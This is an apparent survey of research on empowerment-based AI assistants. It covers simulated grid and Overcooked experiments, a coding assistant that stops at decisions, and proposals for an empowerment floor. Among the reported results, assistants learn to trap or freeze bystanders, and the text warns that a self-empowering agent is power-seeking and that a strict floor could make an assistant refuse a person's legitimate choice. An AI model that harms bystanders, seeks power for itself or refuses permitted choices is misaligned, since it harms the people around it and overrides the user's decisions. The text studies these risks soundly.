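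*AvE* also describes a simpler test in which blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid. An assistant that increased the number of places the person could reach freed them in all 100 trials. The person then took 4.8 steps on average to reach their goal, compared with 1.9 when the assistant was given the goal. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from all the possible places succeeded only half of the time, because it sometimes put a block on the goal itself. A floor would not necessarily prevent that mistake. If the hallway robot blocks the only one of the eight places that the resident cares about, the resident still has $\log_2 7\approx2.8$ bits of empowerment, well above a 2-bit floor.

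The contrastive method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* allowed training on images. Myers and colleagues tested it in Overcooked, a game where two cooks prepare dishes together. The assistant worked with a simulated cook trained by imitation. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Contrastive empowerment | Inferred reward | Variance bonus | Random assistant |
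|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped kitchen, an assistant that maximised variance did far worse than one that moved at random. These scores measure how much the assistants helped, but not the cook's empowerment in bits, which the contrastive method estimates only up to an unknown constant.

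Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, a person's average reward is at least proportional to the square root of their total effective empowerment. A floor on effective empowerment would therefore also guarantee a minimum average reward, and a floor four times as high would double that minimum. The proof assumes that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, that every state is reachable, and that the person's possible rewards favour no state over another.

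In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested their goal-based measure of power in a small grid. A robot rewarded only for the person's power learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way in all five training runs. It had no other task, so it did not have to give up any reward to open the door. The experiment therefore did not test whether a robot would give up reward to keep the way clear, as the hallway robot must.

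### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models with Empower, a method for training coding assistants. The method is based on the observation that a programmer exercises little control while typing something predictable, because the next token cannot carry more information about the finished program than its own entropy. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

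To build the training data, Ellis and colleagues cut a program at a random point and measured how surprising a language model $\hat\pi$ found the text that followed. They kept the longest continuation whose total surprise was below a threshold $\eta$:

$$i^*=\max\{i:\ -\log_2\hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid\text{text so far})<\eta\}.$$

The assistant then learned to write exactly that much. With $\eta=4$ bits, the model had to give the whole continuation a probability above one sixteenth. The data came from 4,138 programming problems, each with a language model's attempted solution, so the method needed no human feedback.

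In a study, 18 participants each spent 15 minutes with Empower and 15 with an untrained model whose suggestions could not exceed 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. Afterwards, 78 per cent said they would rather use Empower. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the accepted characters. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and the other assistant about 333, so each person accepted roughly 17 from Empower and 21 from the other. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, which could explain part of the preference. It did, though, help a simulated programmer solve more problems than assistants limited to 10 tokens did.

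The threshold $\eta$, measured in bits, limits how much the assistant takes over but sets no minimum on what the programmer has left. Even if every suggestion stayed below 4 bits, 17 accepted suggestions could together settle up to 68 bits of the program. A predictable line of code can also destroy options, for example by deleting a folder that the programmer needs later. Ellis and colleagues applied the threshold only when they selected training examples. A designer could enforce the limit after training by cutting off each new suggestion at 4 bits. To enforce a floor, the designer would also have to estimate what the programmer could still do after accepting the text.

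### What happens to bystanders

An assistant that empowers one person can disempower another. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the first version of a paper on bystanders, introduced Disempower-Grid, a set of grid environments in which an assistant serves a user while a bystander moves around the same space. The user and the bystander can both reach their goals, so they are not competing.

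In one layout, the assistant had to free the user from a corner. It pushed a box into the hallway and left it there, which trapped the bystander. Moving aside would have left the user equally well off. In another layout, the assistant could freeze the bystander for a few steps, and it learned to do so more and more often. The bystander lost control under all four objectives that the assistant was trained to maximise: an estimate of effective empowerment, the variance bonus and two measures of how many places the user could reach.

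Yang and colleagues then generated 110 variants of the box-pushing environment with different goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them (96 per cent). In the later version of the paper, which covers more kinds of generated layout, the share ranged from 27 to 96 per cent. These figures don't estimate how often the problem would arise in real houses. In the paper's first version, for example, every layout contained a bottleneck and the user started out trapped.

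The later version also gives a condition under which the bystander must lose. Suppose the assistant takes harmful actions, such as closing a hallway, more often than a reference assistant would. Let $\eta$ now be the discounted number of extra harmful actions, $\delta$ the least empowerment that each one costs the bystander, and $\epsilon$ the most that the assistant's other behaviour could give back. The bystander's total loss is then at least

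$$\eta\delta-\epsilon.$$

This is mostly bookkeeping, but it shows what a designer would have to measure to predict the harm from a small number of actions.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment, 52 per cent now showed a gain and the rest showed no significant change. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell significantly.

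Maximizing the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment still permits large losses for one of them. If moving a box raises the user's empowerment from 1 bit to 3 and lowers the bystander's from 2 bits to 1, the total rises from 3 to 4, so the assistant moves the box. A 2-bit floor for the bystander would forbid it. Yang and colleagues' problem definition requires the assistant not to significantly disempower bystanders, but none of the objectives they trained with enforces this limit.

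Their way of measuring empowerment would also need changes. It covers only the next few steps, so a blocked hallway barely affects the estimate until the bystander is close to the blockage. It also lets the person choose only the first action and makes the rest random, which understates what they could do with a plan. Such an estimate can show that one assistant is worse than another but still be useless for checking that empowerment stays above a floor of 2 bits.

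### A minimum on reward instead of empowerment

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, study the reverse of the floor problem. Their agent maximises its own empowerment subject to a minimum on expected reward:

$$\max_{p(a)}\ I(A;S'\mid s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[Q(s,A)]\ge \bar Q_s.$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of the agent's next few actions, $S'$ is the state it leads to, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out sequence $a$ and then behaves optimally. Suppose an agent can reach any of eight places and earns 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. With no minimum reward, its empowerment is 3 bits. If it must earn at least 0.5 on average, it has to choose the kitchen half of the time, which reduces its empowerment to about 2.4 bits. If it must earn 1, it has to choose the kitchen every time, and its empowerment is 0 bits.

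The algorithm starts with all action sequences equally likely and repeatedly updates their probabilities:

$$p_{k+1}(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_k(a)\,\exp\!\big(I_k(a)+\mu\,Q(s,a)\big).$$

The term $I_k(a)$ measures how much the results of sequence $a$ differ from the average result, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A sequence becomes more likely if its results are distinctive or its reward is high, and the multiplier $\mu$ sets the balance between the two. In the eight-place example, $\mu\approx1.95$ makes the agent choose the kitchen exactly half the time.

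In a nine-by-nine maze where each step reduces reward by 1, an agent looking two steps ahead with $\mu=0$ had 1.93 bits of empowerment on average. Choosing its first two steps this way lost it 1.78 units of reward compared with the best route. As $\mu$ rose, both numbers fell towards zero. Each pair of values also gives the least reward the agent must give up to meet a floor of that many bits.

However, the method does not carry over to an assistant and a person. An agent that changes its own choices changes how often it sends each message through a fixed channel. Mutual information is a concave function of those frequencies, so the problem is easy to solve. An assistant changes the channel itself, which makes the problem non-convex, as with the swapped buttons.

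Catenacci Volpi and Polani used the same multiplier in every state and observed the resulting reward, rather than choosing a minimum reward. The effect of a given multiplier depended heavily on the maze. In one maze, an agent with a multiplier of $\mu=0.03$ stopped at the entrance to a narrow tunnel and never reached its goal, since the tunnel offered few options. With $\mu=0.04$ it stopped one cell inside, and with $\mu=0.17$ it went all the way through. In another maze, an agent with $\mu=0.03$ reached its goal by taking a longer route around the tunnel. A multiplier tuned in one environment could therefore give a quite different level of control in another.

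When the researchers moved the goal to a random place after five to eight steps, the agent that had detoured along the open route did at least as well as one that had taken the shortest path, and perhaps slightly better. A drop in an agent's own empowerment can also be a safety signal that it is nearing failure, because an agent that breaks down completely has 0 bits of empowerment.

They also tried to recompute the reward estimates and the empowered policy from each other until both stopped changing, but the process oscillated, as the hallway robot did when the designer remeasured empowerment after each update.

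*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) continues this line of work by training an agent to seek states where it has a strong influence on the future. Its method underestimates empowerment when the search for the most empowering behaviour is incomplete, which is safer for a floor than overestimating it. But the empowerment is again the agent's own, and a floor on a robot's own empowerment would give it a reason to protect its options even when doing so reduces the resident's options. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a power-seeking agent.

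### The missing experiment

Disempower-Grid would be a good place to test a floor. Its grids are small enough that a designer could probably compute empowerment almost exactly over short horizons, and training one assistant for 25,000 episodes takes about three minutes on a single graphics card. The assistant would need a task of its own that conflicts with the person's control, such as storing boxes when the hallway is the most convenient place to put them, or every method would look successful.

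The researchers would then train separate assistants with no floor, a fixed weight, an adaptive multiplier, a CVaR constraint or a shield. All of them should use the same threshold, horizon and definition of empowerment. Because the methods enforce different kinds of constraint, the researchers should score every assistant on the same outcomes: its task reward, the person's average empowerment, the share of steps below the floor, and the largest shortfall.

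Experimenters should count breaches during training and again after freezing the final policy. If the shield's model is correct, the shield should allow none in either period, while the multiplier will probably allow many during training. Comparing the final policies is more interesting. If about 3,000 independent test episodes contain no breach, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of episodes would contain one. Some of these tests should use layouts the assistant has never seen, because a fixed weight that works in the training layouts may fail elsewhere.

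Researchers should also test each method with both the computed empowerment and a learned estimate, using the computed value to count breaches in both cases. If breaches appear only with the estimate, the estimate is at fault, not the enforcement method. With five methods, two kinds of measurement and 20 training runs for each combination, the basic experiment needs 200 runs, which would take about ten hours at three minutes each. Computing empowerment and building the shield would add to this time.

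Several variations would test problems that the basic version leaves out:

- Some boxes are too heavy to move once they arrive.
- The person has to choose a route before seeing what the assistant will do.
- The person becomes unable to use part of the house, which puts the floor out of reach.
- The person wants to give up some options, for example by filling their own hallway with furniture.

The last variation matters because people often choose to have fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can no longer travel as freely. An assistant under a strict floor might refuse to help with such a choice, and the refusal would be scored as a success if the measure were the number of breaches.

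Ji and colleagues prove that, in environments with continuous states and rewards, a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still give an agent almost no ability to adapt to a new reward. A test of the floor should therefore also give the person goals that the assistant doesn't know about and count how many the person reaches. If an assistant kept the person above 2 bits of empowerment but the person reached no more goals than without a floor, the floor would be constraining the wrong quantity.

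Finding out whether 2 bits feels like enough control would take a study with real people rather than simulated ones. As in the Lunar Lander study, participants would try both versions of the assistant, here with and without the floor, and wouldn't know which was which. The 20 participants in the Lunar Lander study rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. A study of the floor would probably need more participants, and it should ask them about specific moments when the assistant took an option away.
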